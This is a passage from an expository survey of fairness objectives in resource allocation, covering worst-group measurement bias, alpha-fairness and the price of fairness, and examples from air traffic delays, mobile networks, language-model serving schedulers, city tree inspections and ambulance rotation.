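Suppose 20 groups all have a true satisfaction rate of 80%, and the developer collects 100 ratings from each. Each group's measured rate will typically differ from the true rate by about 4 points. The lowest measured rate will average around 72% with 20 groups and around 69% with 100. A developer who puts extra work into the lowest-rated group will usually see its rate recover to about 80% in the next survey, even if the work achieved nothing, because the first result was mostly bad luck.

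Small groups are especially likely to rank last by chance. If 19 groups supply 1,000 ratings each and one equally well-served group supplies 25, the small group will come last in nearly four surveys out of ten. It will come first about as often, but a max-min objective responds only to the group in last place.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, groups images by both content and visual style, so K kinds of each produce K² groups. Even if every group's accuracy is a random draw from the same distribution, the expected accuracy of the worst group falls as K grows. The paper concludes that worst-case measures may be unreliable when groups are numerous and small. It also tries choosing models by accuracy on their three worst groups, which is close to a tail average.

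Measures of the gap between groups have the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that the usual measures exaggerate differences, most of all when some groups are small, and may prompt developers to fix a model that already serves every group equally well. According to slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), such unnecessary adjustments could make a model worse for everybody. The slides also correct the measured variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error and replacing any negative result with zero. In the 20-group example, the measured variance and the average squared standard error would both be about 16 squared points, so the corrected variance would be close to zero.

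That correction shows whether the groups differ, but not which one is worst off. To identify that group, statisticians often pull each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly for small groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares a method that pulls heavily with one that adapts to the data, using educational test scores for which the true group averages are known. The table gives the average error in the estimates.

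| True group averages | People per group | Heavy pull | Adaptive pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 |
| Similar | More than 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Different | 3 or fewer | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Different | 11 to 30 | 8.7 | 7.8 |

Pulling estimates strongly towards the average across groups cuts the error by more than half in the smallest groups. But it does slightly worse when groups really differ and have 11 to 30 people each, because it moves accurate estimates towards an average that doesn't apply to them. Similarly, in simulations in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), methods that pool information across groups did well with small samples, while methods that treated each group separately did better with larger ones.

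Pulling estimates towards the average is risky for the people max-min is supposed to protect, because a small group that really is badly served will look better served than it is. Leaving small groups out of the analysis is worse, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* argues that it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. A developer can often do better by collecting more ratings from the groups that seem worst off and using only the new ratings to check whether the problem is real.

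## What lies between the average and the worst case, and what does fairness cost?

Alpha-fairness is a family of objectives that ranges from the mean to max-min, set by a single parameter, α. Raising α gives more priority to the worse-off. The economist Anthony Atkinson studied this family of functions in 1970 as a way to express aversion to inequality, building on earlier work about aversion to risk.

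For utilities u₁, …, uₙ, none of them negative, the operator maximises

W = (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α) if α is not 1, and

W = log u₁ + … + log uₙ if α is 1.

A small gain for someone with utility u raises W by u^(−α) per unit. At α = 0, every unit counts the same. At α = 1, a unit counts half as much for someone who has twice as much. Chen and Hooker express this as an exchange rate: a gain of one unit for a worse-off person i offsets a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for a better-off person j. The table shows how many units Bob could lose for each unit Ann gains without lowering W, assuming small changes.

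| α | Bob has twice as much as Ann | Bob has ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |

Only the ratio between the two people's utilities matters, so the operator can measure everyone in either minutes or seconds. Adding the same amount to everyone's utility brings the ratios closer to 1 and so changes the result, which is why alpha-fairness needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero. When α is 1 or more, a single person at zero makes W minus infinity, so the operator will never leave anyone there if possible.

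### Three users of a network

Suppose two network links are connected in series, and each can carry 1 unit of data per second. Ann's data uses only the first link, Bob's uses only the second, and Cara's uses both. If Cara gets y, that leaves 1 − y each for Ann and Bob, so the total is 2 − y.

At the alpha-fair allocation, a small increase in Cara's share raises W as much as the resulting decrease in Ann's and Bob's shares lowers it, so y^(−α) = 2(1 − y)^(−α), which gives y = 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)). The last column shows the price of fairness, the share of the greatest possible total that the operator gives up.

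| α | Ann and Bob, each | Cara | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 21% |
| Max-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |

The mean objective gives Cara nothing, because each unit of her data takes up twice as much capacity as Ann's or Bob's. Proportional fairness gives her a third of each link, so she uses 0.67 units of capacity in total, the same as Ann and Bob each use. Max-min gives her the same speed as the others, so she uses twice as much capacity as either of them. Most of her gain comes at low values of α. Raising α from 0 to 1 takes her two thirds of the way to the max-min allocation, while raising it from 2 to infinity adds less than a tenth of a unit.

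### How phones share a mast

According to *TailO-RAN* (2025), most commercial schedulers for mobile networks use variants of proportional fairness, which lies between the average and worst-case objectives. A mast's scheduler divides radio capacity among phones many times a second, while the quality of each phone's connection keeps changing. *Energy Efficient Downlink mMIMO Using Dynamic Antenna and Power Adaptation* (2026) sets out the usual rule. For each block of capacity, the scheduler divides the speed each phone could get right now by its recent average speed, and gives the block to the phone with the highest ratio.

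This amounts to maximising the sum of logarithms one step at a time, because a small increase in a phone's average speed R raises log R by about 1/R times that increase. In *Radio Resource Management for the Uplink of Hybrid Beamforming Systems* (2026), the new average after each time slot is (1 − 1/W) times the old one plus 1/W times the speed in that slot, where W is the number of slots the average covers. While a phone receives nothing, its average falls, so its ratio rises until it is served.

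Suppose Ann is close to the mast and Bob is far away. At any moment each connection is equally likely to be good or poor, independently of the other. Ann can receive 12 megabits per second when her connection is good and 8 when it is poor, and Bob can receive 1.2 or 0.8. The table gives their average speeds.

| Rule | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Taking turns | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
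| Proportional fairness | 5.5 | 0.55 | 6.05 |
| Max-min | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.9 |

Under proportional fairness, Ann and Bob each get half of the mast's time, but both are 10% faster than if they simply took turns, because the scheduler serves each of them when their own connection is good. Switching to a max-min scheduler, which would spend nearly all of the mast's time on Bob, would gain him about 0.4 megabits and lose Ann 4.6. Engineers understandably settled on proportional fairness as the middle course. But it still gives Bob only a tenth of Ann's speed, though he may pay as much for his contract, and this result is fair by the proportional definition.

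Alpha-fairness can also be a training objective. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts a method for training several different agents together, so that they learn to increase the alpha-fair function of their results.

### How high the price can go

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas and colleagues ask how much of the total a fair allocation could ever cost, whatever the service. They make two assumptions. The set of achievable utilities must be convex, which means that any mixture of two achievable lists of utilities is achievable too. And everyone must be able to reach the same maximum utility if the operator ignores everybody else. With n parties, the price is then at most

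1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min.

A shortened version of their argument shows where the first bound comes from. Rescale utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the proportionally fair allocation. From there, the percentage gains and losses of any feasible change sum to zero or less, so every feasible allocation u satisfies

u₁/z₁ + … + uₙ/zₙ ≤ n.

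One feasible allocation gives person j a utility of 1, so 1/zⱼ can't exceed n. Everybody therefore gets at least 1/n under the fair allocation.

Let u be the allocation with the greatest total, T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, T² is at most the sum of the uⱼ/zⱼ times the sum of the uⱼzⱼ. The first sum is at most n, so the second is at least T²/n. Since every zⱼ is at least 1/n, the sum of the (1 − uⱼ)zⱼ is at least (n − T)/n. The sums of the uⱼzⱼ and the (1 − uⱼ)zⱼ add up to the fair total, which is therefore at least (T² + n − T)/n. Dividing by T shows that the fair total is at least T/n + 1/T − 1/n of the greatest total. This bound is smallest when T = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

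For max-min, let φ be the highest level that everyone can reach together, so the fair total is at least nφ. Convexity guarantees weights, one per person and adding up to 1, for which no feasible weighted total exceeds φ. No single weight exceeds φ, because each person could reach 1. In the allocation with the greatest total, the weighted sum of people's shortfalls from 1 is at least 1 − φ. Since no weight exceeds φ, the unweighted shortfalls add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ, so the greatest total is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of nφ to this bound is lowest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

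| Parties | Proportional fairness, highest price | Max-min, highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9996% |

These are ceilings, and ordinary networks can reach them. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cara, the price of max-min fairness is 25%, the highest possible for three parties. An example for 100 parties is a network of ten links in a row, each with a capacity of 1, where ten users need one link each and ninety need all ten. The greatest total is 10, which the operator gets by serving only the one-link users. Proportional fairness gives each of those users 0.1 and each of the other ninety 0.01, for a total of 1.9, which is 81% less. A high price of fairness often reflects the efficient plan as much as the fair one, and here the efficient plan leaves ninety of the hundred users with nothing.

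For an operator with a million separate users, the bounds guarantee almost nothing, because they allow a fair allocation to lose nearly all of the total. But an operator who divides capacity among four regions or four kinds of customer knows in advance that proportional fairness will reduce the total by at most a quarter, and max-min fairness by at most 36%. The protection then applies to each group as a whole, so somebody inside a group may still do badly.

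*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) improves the first bound by finding the exact ceiling on the loss from proportional fairness for any number of parties. The original bound is exact only when the number of parties is a square number. The ceiling falls from 8.6% to 6.7% for two parties and from about 18% to 16.7% for three, which is exactly the loss in the network example.

The assumption of equal maximums matters more. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that if some parties could gain far more than others, the ceiling on the loss under both rules rises to nearly 1 − 1/n, or 50% for two parties and 75% for four. Suppose Ann would get 100 from the whole of a resource and Bob would get 1. Each rule gives them half of it, for a total of 50.5 instead of the 100 Ann could get alone. Max-min here means the rescaled version, which gives each person the same share of their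 own maximum. Without rescaling, the loss can be larger. In the earlier example of ten users, one of them a hundred times harder to serve, equalising benefits reduces the total by 91%, whereas the ceiling for ten parties with equal maximums is 67%.

The loss in total utility from fairness also depends on whether the set of achievable utilities is convex. Suppose the operator can give everything to Ann or everything to Bob, for a utility of 1 either way, or split the resource so that each gets only 0.1. This could happen with two radio transmitters that interfere with each other. Under max-min, the operator chooses the split, and the total drops from 1 to 0.2. If Ann and Bob accept a coin toss instead, each has an expected utility of 0.5 and the total stays at 1. The lottery makes the set of utilities convex, but only if the operator judges fairness by people's chances before the toss, because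 afterwards one of them still has nothing.

The price of fairness can be much lower in typical cases than in the worst case, as with the indivisible items of random value mentioned earlier. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* extends that result to a broad class of distributions, provided that values are drawn independently and very high ones are rare enough. With 100 users, 100 items and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formula gives the worst-off user a value of about 0.95. No item is worth more than 1 to anyone, so the price of fairness is at most about 5%, compared with a worst-case ceiling of 96%.

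### The price of efficiency

An operator who stops short of max-min keeps more of the total, but the worst-off user gets less. Bertsimas and colleagues also measure this loss in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*. Their *price of efficiency* is the drop in the lowest utility as a share of its max-min value. In the network example, Cara gets 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.5 under max-min, so the price of efficiency is 33%.

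They bound both prices for every α, under the same two assumptions. As n grows, the share of the greatest total that survives in the worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). The share of the max-min level that the worst-off person is sure to keep shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/α). Raising α makes the first guarantee weaker and the second stronger. Their formulas give these ceilings for four parties:

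| α | Price of fairness, at most | Price of efficiency, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| Max-min | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a manager with four parties should consider only values between about 0.5 and 2, or choose one of the extremes. Above 2, the upper bound on the loss in the total hardly rises, so the manager may as well choose max-min. Below 0.5, the worst-off party has so little protection that the manager may as well maximise the total.

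With very many parties, no value of α gives much assurance about either price. The two guarantees shrink at the same rate when α is about 1.6, and with a million parties each is then on the order of a few hundredths of one per cent.

### Four airlines and two days of bad weather

The same paper tests these ideas on a real dispute. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can fly, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which flights wait. At the time of the study, it gave out the remaining slots in the order of the original schedule, a rule called ration by schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that minimised total delay instead, and promised to cut it by close to 10%. Delays cost US passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008.

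By 2012 the FAA had adopted none of these proposals, and Bertsimas and colleagues give fairness as one of the main reasons. The proposals did not consider how the airlines would share the savings, and *The Price of Fairness* adds that some airlines might have done worse than under the existing rule. A plan saves no time unless it is implemented, so comparing the mean with a fairer objective here partly means comparing a plan that was not adopted with one that the airlines might accept.

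The researchers used historical schedules for four airlines, with about 4,000 flights a day at 54 airports, and studied two days when storms disrupted traffic across the country. Their model tracks each flight through every airport and sector of airspace, limits how many planes each can handle, and accounts for late planes that delay later flights. An airline's utility is the number of minutes of delay it saves compared with ration by schedule. A minute of delay in the air counts as one and a half minutes on the ground, because it burns more fuel and raises safety concerns. The table gives the results for 13 May 2005.

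| Airline | Delay under the existing rule | Saved, mean objective | Saved, α = 0.5 | Saved, α = 1 | Saved, α = 2 | Saved, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 802.5 | 892.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,492.5 | 1,215 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 46,821 | 4,230 | 4,020 | 3,952.5 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

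The mean objective saves the most time, but gives more than half of it to Airline 4 and none to Airline 1. Max-min gives every airline the same saving, but saves 360 fewer minutes in total, or about 9% less. An α of 0.5 saves only 210 fewer minutes than the mean objective and brings Airline 1 most of the way to its max-min saving. On the other day, 27 July 2006, the mean objective saved 3,337.5 minutes and left two of the four airlines with nothing. Max-min saved 3,150 minutes, with 787.5 for each airline.

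Saving each airline the same amount of delay does not treat them equally in every sense. On 13 May, max-min removes 13% of Airline 2's delay but only 6% of Airline 3's, because Airline 3 had more than twice as much to begin with. The study starts from the existing rule and divides the improvements on it among the airlines, as a bargaining theorist would.

Bertsimas and colleagues then repeated the experiment, counting minutes of delay for passengers instead of flights, and the price of fairness rose sharply.

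| Day and measure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May, flight-minutes | 5% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 27 July, flight-minutes | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 13 May, passenger-minutes | 14% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| 27 July, passenger-minutes | 15% | 21% | 24% | 27% |

On 13 May the mean objective saved about 576,000 passenger-minutes, all of them for Airlines 3 and 4. Max-min saved about 398,000, or 31% less, split equally among the four airlines. Airlines 3 and 4 carried 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so moving a minute of savings from one of their flights to Airline 1 or 2 reduces the total. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the 31% reduction. If the operator had a fixed number of flight-minutes to give away and could move them freely between airlines, giving all four equal passenger-minutes would make the total 23% lower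 than its maximum.

The unit of measurement can matter more than α. On both days, full max-min in flight-minutes lost less efficiency than the mildest fair objective in passenger-minutes. In *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, Montlaur and Delgado (2020) also compared the two units, for planes held on the ground because their destination is short of capacity. They report that passengers are more sensitive than flights to how the optimiser assigns delay, and recommend taking passengers into account. They also found cases where one group could gain without any loss to the other.

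The air traffic results come from a model rather than a trial, and cover two days and about a ninth of the country's domestic flights. They are good evidence that the price of fairness can be far below its upper bound, which is 36% for max-min fairness with four parties, but weaker evidence of how high it would be on other days or with more airlines.

### Choosing alpha

Chen and Hooker object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so a manager has no basis for choosing its value. The limit Δ in the Hooker–Williams rule is at least measured in units of utility. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), people usually choose α by solving the problem for several values, calculating a fairness index for each result, and keeping one with an acceptable trade-off.

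A fairness index can be a poor guide, however. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which three people have utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 under one option and 0.45, 0.55 and 0.72 under another. The first option has the higher total and the higher minimum, but the second scores as fairer on the Gini coefficient, the standard deviation and several other common indices because its utilities are closer together. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore judge fairness by the lowest utility.

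They suggest two ways to choose α from their bounds. A manager can set a limit on the loss of total utility and pick the highest α guaranteed to keep the loss within it. For four parties and a limit of 20%, the formula gives an α of about 0.6, and the study uses 0.5. The manager can also pick the α at which the two bounds are equal, which is about 2 for four parties.

On 13 May, measured in flight-minutes, an α of 2 would have reduced the total saving by 7.6% and left the worst-off airline within 4% of its max-min saving. Somebody who had known that day's figures in advance might have chosen α = 1 to balance the two losses, at 6.6% and 7.7%, so the general method did nearly as well. The 20% limit worked less well. An α of 0.5 reduced the total saving by only 5%, and even max-min would have stayed well within the limit, so Airline 1 would have given up 165 minutes unnecessarily. With passenger-minutes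 the caution was more reasonable, since an α of 0.5 reduced the total saving by about 15% and max-min would have exceeded the limit on both days.

A manager could avoid some of this caution by working out the trade-off from past data. Bertsimas and colleagues advise against this for the FAA because the answer would depend on which past days were used, and rival airlines would argue about the selection. An α taken from the bounds doesn't depend on any particular day, and the airlines could agree on it before they know which of them the next storm will hurt. This argument is sensible where the parties distrust each other, but an operator with plenty of representative data and no such disputes has less reason to plan for the worst case.

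Neither method determines how much total utility is worth giving up. In the first, the manager chooses the amount. The second requires the percentage loss in total utility to equal the percentage loss for the worst-off party. But a 10% loss in the total is a different kind of loss from a 10% loss for the worst-off party, and the mathematics doesn't make them equally bad. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off would not want the two percentages to match.

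A manager can also choose α by setting an exchange rate, which partly answers Chen and Hooker's objection. If Bob has twice as much as Ann, the manager decides how much he could lose for each unit she gains before the change stops being worthwhile. An answer of two units gives an α of 1, and an answer of four gives an α of 2. But each answer also fixes the exchange rate for every other gap between two people. A manager who says four must also accept a loss of 100 units for each unit gained when the better-off person has ten times as much, and may well find that too high. In that case, no single value of α fits the manager's beliefs.

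## Who counts as one user, and over what period?

Every objective discussed so far starts from a list of users and a number for how each fares. Somebody has to decide who is on the list and whether the number covers an hour, a month or longer. These choices can matter as much as the formula. In the air traffic study, for example, the price of fairness rose sharply after a switch from flight-minutes to passenger-minutes. Services that run language models face a similar choice, because some customers send far more requests than others, and a request may contain one line of text or a whole book.

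### Requests, customers and tokens

Suppose a server can process 6,000 tokens a minute for two customers. Ann's requests take 100 tokens each and Bob's take 500. Bob sends 12 requests a minute, and Ann sends either 60 or 180. The table shows how many requests the server completes each minute.

| What the server treats equally | Ann sends 60 | Ann sends 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, in order of arrival | Ann 30, Bob 6 | Ann 45, Bob 3 |
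| Customers, by number of requests | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 10, Bob 10 |
| Customers, by number of tokens | Ann 30, Bob 6 | Ann 30, Bob 6 |

If the server takes requests in order of arrival, Ann gains by sending more of them, and Bob loses half of his service without changing anything. Under the other two rules, she gains nothing by doing this. But if the server completes the same number of requests for each of them, it does five times as much work for Bob as for Ann.

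Some schedulers deliberately treat the single request as the unit, including the short-request-first methods described earlier and *FREESH* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025). *FREESH* serves the request with the least time to spare before its deadline, after allowing for the work still to do. This calculation doesn't depend on who sent the request, so a customer can still gain by sending more requests.

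Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, chose the customer as the unit and tokens as the measure. An output token counts twice as much as an input token, because a model reads a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), works as follows:

1. Every customer has a counter that starts at zero.
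2. When memory becomes free, the server finds the waiting customer with the lowest counter, starts that customer's oldest request and adds the length of the prompt to the counter.
3. Each time the model writes a token for a customer, that customer's counter rises by 2.
4. When a customer with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises their counter to the lowest level among the customers already waiting, unless it is higher already.

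The scheduler doesn't have to predict an answer's length, because the third step charges for each token as it appears. The fourth step stops customers from saving up credit while they are idle and then taking over the server.

Sheng and colleagues prove a guarantee for any two customers who both have requests waiting throughout some period. The service they receive can differ by at most twice the larger of L and 2M weighted tokens, where L is the longest possible prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory. In their main tests M was 10,000, so the limit was 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with a prompt and an answer of 256 tokens each. The limit does not depend on how long the period lasts. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a limit less than half as large.

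In one test, two customers sent 90 and 180 requests a minute, both more than their share of the server's capacity. First come, first served gave the heavier sender more service, while VTC gave both nearly equal service. A second test replayed a log from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models, and compared VTC with the common practice of limiting each customer's requests per minute. The gap in the table is the difference in service between each customer and the best-served one, excluding service the customer didn't request.

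| Rule | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |
| Limit of 20 | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 5 | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |

A limit of 5 requests a minute produced the smallest gaps, but it left more than half of the server's capacity unused. VTC narrows the gaps less, but it doesn't turn anyone away when there is room. The test provides little evidence about individual people, because each of the 27 "customers" was one of the language models on the website, with all of its visitors' requests pooled.

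A similar problem arises with real accounts. If Ann opens a second account in the earlier example, VTC gives her two thirds of the server instead of half. A company whose thousand employees share one account gets no more than a single person does. In Sheng and colleagues' weighted version, a customer with a weight of 2 gets twice as much service, but the operator still has to decide what entitles a customer to a higher weight.

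Providers also cap how much each subscriber may use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying users of its Claude models, on top of existing limits that reset every five hours, and said the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, based on usage at the time. That figure doesn't show what share of total usage the limits affect. If the heaviest 5% of subscribers accounted for half of all tokens, capping them could free a lot of capacity for everyone else. The two limits also restrict different people. Someone who runs a program day and night can use up a five-hour allowance more than 30 times a week, which only the weekly limit prevents. But a weekly limit can also stop someone who has one very busy week and uses nothing for the rest of the month.

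### What should a token cost?

Customers often send the same text many times, for instance when they ask ten questions about one long document. The server can keep its work on that text in memory and reuse it. VTC still counts the whole document toward the customer's usage each time, and it switches between customers so often that the server may lose the stored work and have to repeat it.

*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts input toward a customer's usage only if the server has to process it. If a customer asks ten separate questions about a 20,000-token document, VTC counts 200,000 document tokens, while this method counts 20,000 as long as the text stays in memory. The scheduler gives each customer an allowance, Q. It first serves the requests that can reuse the most stored text, but skips customers who have used up their allowance. When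 every waiting customer has run out, it gives each of them another Q.

A larger Q lets the server stay with one customer's document for longer, but it weakens the guarantee. The service received by two customers who are always waiting can differ by up to 2(U + Q), where U is the most service a single request could use. D²LPM, a version for several machines, also gives each customer a budget on each machine, so that a customer doesn't stay on one machine merely because their text is stored there. Its limit on the difference is 2(U + Q) times the number of machines.

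In tests with up to eight processors, D²LPM handled up to 2.87 times as much work as VTC. When some customers deliberately overloaded the system, the others waited on average about three times as long under VTC as under D²LPM. They also waited about three times as long under Preble, which reuses stored text but doesn't guarantee fairness. Strict equality can therefore hurt the customers it is supposed to protect if it slows the whole service down enough. D²LPM scored slightly lower than VTC on a standard index of equality, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its looser limits. But the index also counts shared text in full, while D²LPM intentionally doesn't count it towards a customer's usage, so the two schedulers were partly designed for different kinds of equality.

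Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, object that customers with equal token counts can have very different experiences. Many short requests and a few long ones may add up to the same total, yet differ in how long people wait and how efficiently the hardware runs. Equinox therefore keeps two counters for each customer. When it starts a request, the user counter rises by

(input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × (time already waited + predicted running time)).

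A request with 100 input and 400 output tokens has a numerator of 1,700. If time is measured in seconds and the request is expected to run for 10 seconds, it adds 850 to the user counter when it starts at once, but only 425 if it has already waited 20 seconds. A customer's counter therefore rises less when their request has waited, so they get another turn sooner. The hardware counter rises with the speed and processor use predicted for the request. The server picks the customer with the lowest combined score, which gives the user counter a weight of 0.7 and the hardware counter a weight of 0.3.

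Equinox has to predict the length of each answer, and Wei and colleagues support it with measurements instead of a theorem like VTC's. When one customer sent long prompts and another requested long answers, Equinox reduced the largest gap in service by 42% and the average gap by 86% compared with VTC. With a simpler predictor the average gap fell by only 9%, so most of the improvement depends on good predictions. Wei and colleagues also report a 13% improvement on an index of equality, but they calculate that index from Equinox's own combined score. Equinox is built to equalise that score and should do well on it, so the gaps in service are better evidence.

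### Equal service between boroughs

City governments also have to choose a unit, and usually choose districts. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, studied how New York's parks department inspects trees after residents report a problem. The city publishes deadlines for these inspections, such as 8 days for illegal tree damage and 14 for hazards, but often misses them. Inspectors generally reach hazards sooner than illegal damage, even though hazards have the longer deadline.

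In the model, the city divides its inspectors between the five boroughs, and each borough divides its share between types of report. Suppose s reports of one type arrive each day and the borough can handle c. The chance that an inspection takes longer than z days is then at most e^(−(c − s)z). If 10 reports arrive each day and the borough can handle 10.5, it can promise to inspect 90% of them within 4.6 days, because e^(−0.5 × 4.6) is about 0.1. If it can handle 11, it can promise to do so within 2.3 days.

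Liu and Garg multiply each report's delay by a weight for urgency, and measure inefficiency by adding up these weighted delays over all reports. To measure inequality, they find the gap between the boroughs with the highest and lowest average weighted delay for each type of report, then add up the gaps. In the simplest version of the model, total weighted delay is lowest when deadlines are proportional to 1/√(s × urgency). A borough with four times as many equally urgent reports then gets a deadline half as long, because spare capacity there speeds up four times as many inspections. The mean objective again favours places with more people to serve.

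The city can't inspect everything, so the researchers also simulated its work with the 75,076 inspection requests from 2019, counting each report that nobody inspected as a 100-day delay. They searched thousands of policies and tested the best ones on later years. The table shows the change from the city's actual record.

| Policy chosen on 2019 data | Total cost, 2019 | Gap between boroughs, 2019 | Total cost, 2022 | Gap between boroughs, 2022 |
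|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | −20% | −18% | −34% | −38% |
| Balanced | −19% | −55% | −34% | −51% |
| Most equal | −10% | −57% | −28% | −47% |

On the 2019 data, the most equal policy had a total cost 12.8% higher than the most efficient one and a gap 48.3% smaller. The balanced policy achieved nearly all of that reduction with a total cost about 1% higher. All three did better than the city had on both measures, partly because a borough with very long delays also adds a lot to the total. Letting inspectors work anywhere in the city would have cut the total by only a further 5.1%. These results come from simulations, and the ranking of the policies wasn't stable. In 2021, the "most equal" policy also had the lowest total cost.

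The results concern equality between boroughs, so two streets in Brooklyn, which has more than two and a half million residents, could get very different service without affecting the gap. The simulation also uses the median delay in each borough, so the slower half of inspections could take much longer without changing the result. The delay is counted from when somebody reports a problem. If residents of one neighbourhood tend to report fallen branches a week late, that week isn't included, although Liu and Garg say that a city could include it.

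Equality between boroughs can also make someone worse off without benefiting anyone. Liu and Garg note that, in the theoretical model, making costs exactly equal may require some unnecessarily long delays. Parfit's objection to valuing equality for its own sake applies here. A planner who tried to make the worst-served borough as well off as possible would have no reason to add those delays.

### Taking turns

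If an allocation repeats every day, people who do badly on one day can do better on another. Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to ambulances in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*. They divided the area into 217 zones, with 19 ambulances and 18 possible bases. To count as covered, a zone needs between one and four ambulances that can reach it within 15 minutes, depending on how densely populated it is. Their planner may move ambulances between bases from one day to the next, but must cover at least 95% of zones every day. Over 30 days, it minimises the difference in the number of days covered between the best-covered and worst-covered zones.

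No single arrangement covers every zone, so any fixed plan leaves at least one zone uncovered for all 30 days. With the best rotation, the worst-covered zone is covered on 22 days. About ten zones are still uncovered on any given day, but which zones these are changes over the 30 days.

The rotation requires many ambulances to change base overnight. The worst-covered zone gets 22 days of coverage if up to 40% of the ambulances can move, but only 15 days in the best plan the researchers found with a limit of 30%. With a limit of 20%, they found no plan within 20 minutes of computing.

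More equality also reduces total cover. If the planner only has to cover 85% of zones each day, the worst-covered zone gets 25 days instead of 22, but the month's total of uncovered days, summed across all zones, roughly doubles from 300 to 620. These figures may overstate the loss of cover, because the planner only minimized the difference between zones and didn't then maximize cover among the plans that achieved that minimum.

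Taking turns helps only when the planner can't achieve the same result by sharing on a single day. Lodi and colleagues prove that taking turns makes no difference if any mixture of two possible plans is also possible and the benefits mix in the same proportions. Two people who share 10 litres of water a day gain nothing by alternating, because they can have 5 litres each every day. But an ambulance can't be divided between two places. Suppose an indivisible item is worth 2 units a day to Ann and 1 to Bob. Only one of them can benefit on any given day, but over three days Ann can have it once and Bob twice, which gives them 2 units each.

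The length of the period affects how equal a plan can be and how much total benefit is lost to make it equal. In one of the paper's examples, two people reach exact equality only after 1,109 rounds, about three years if there is one round a day. But the best plan leaves them about 13% apart after 5 rounds and only 0.1% apart after 15. In another example, a planner has three vans for two districts with two residents each. Each van gives one unit a day to each resident of the district it serves. If equality must hold every day, the planner has to send one van to each district and leave the third idle, so everyone gets 1 unit a day. If it only has to hold over two days, all three vans can serve one district on the first day and the other on the second, so everyone averages 1.5 units a day. This uses the vans' full capacity, while daily equality reduces the total by a third.

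VTC's rule against saving up credit also determines the period over which it treats customers equally. When Sheng and colleagues tested a version without that rule, a customer who had used little of the server in the first five minutes received much more of it than the other customer once both became busy. That is fair over the whole session, since the customer was only catching up, but unfair if customers are entitled to equal treatment at each moment. Equal treatment at each moment seems more practical for a server with live users, because otherwise someone who had been away for a month could slow everyone else down for hours. But a subscriber who pays the same fee every month and rarely uses the service might reasonably prefer that usage be counted over a longer period.

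### Are equal chances enough?

Residents of a Utrecht zone with cover on 22 days out of 30 live through both the covered and uncovered days, but a patient usually has only one emergency. If it happens on an uncovered day, cover on the other days doesn't help. For patients, rotating cover works like a lottery, because it makes their chances more equal but not their outcomes.

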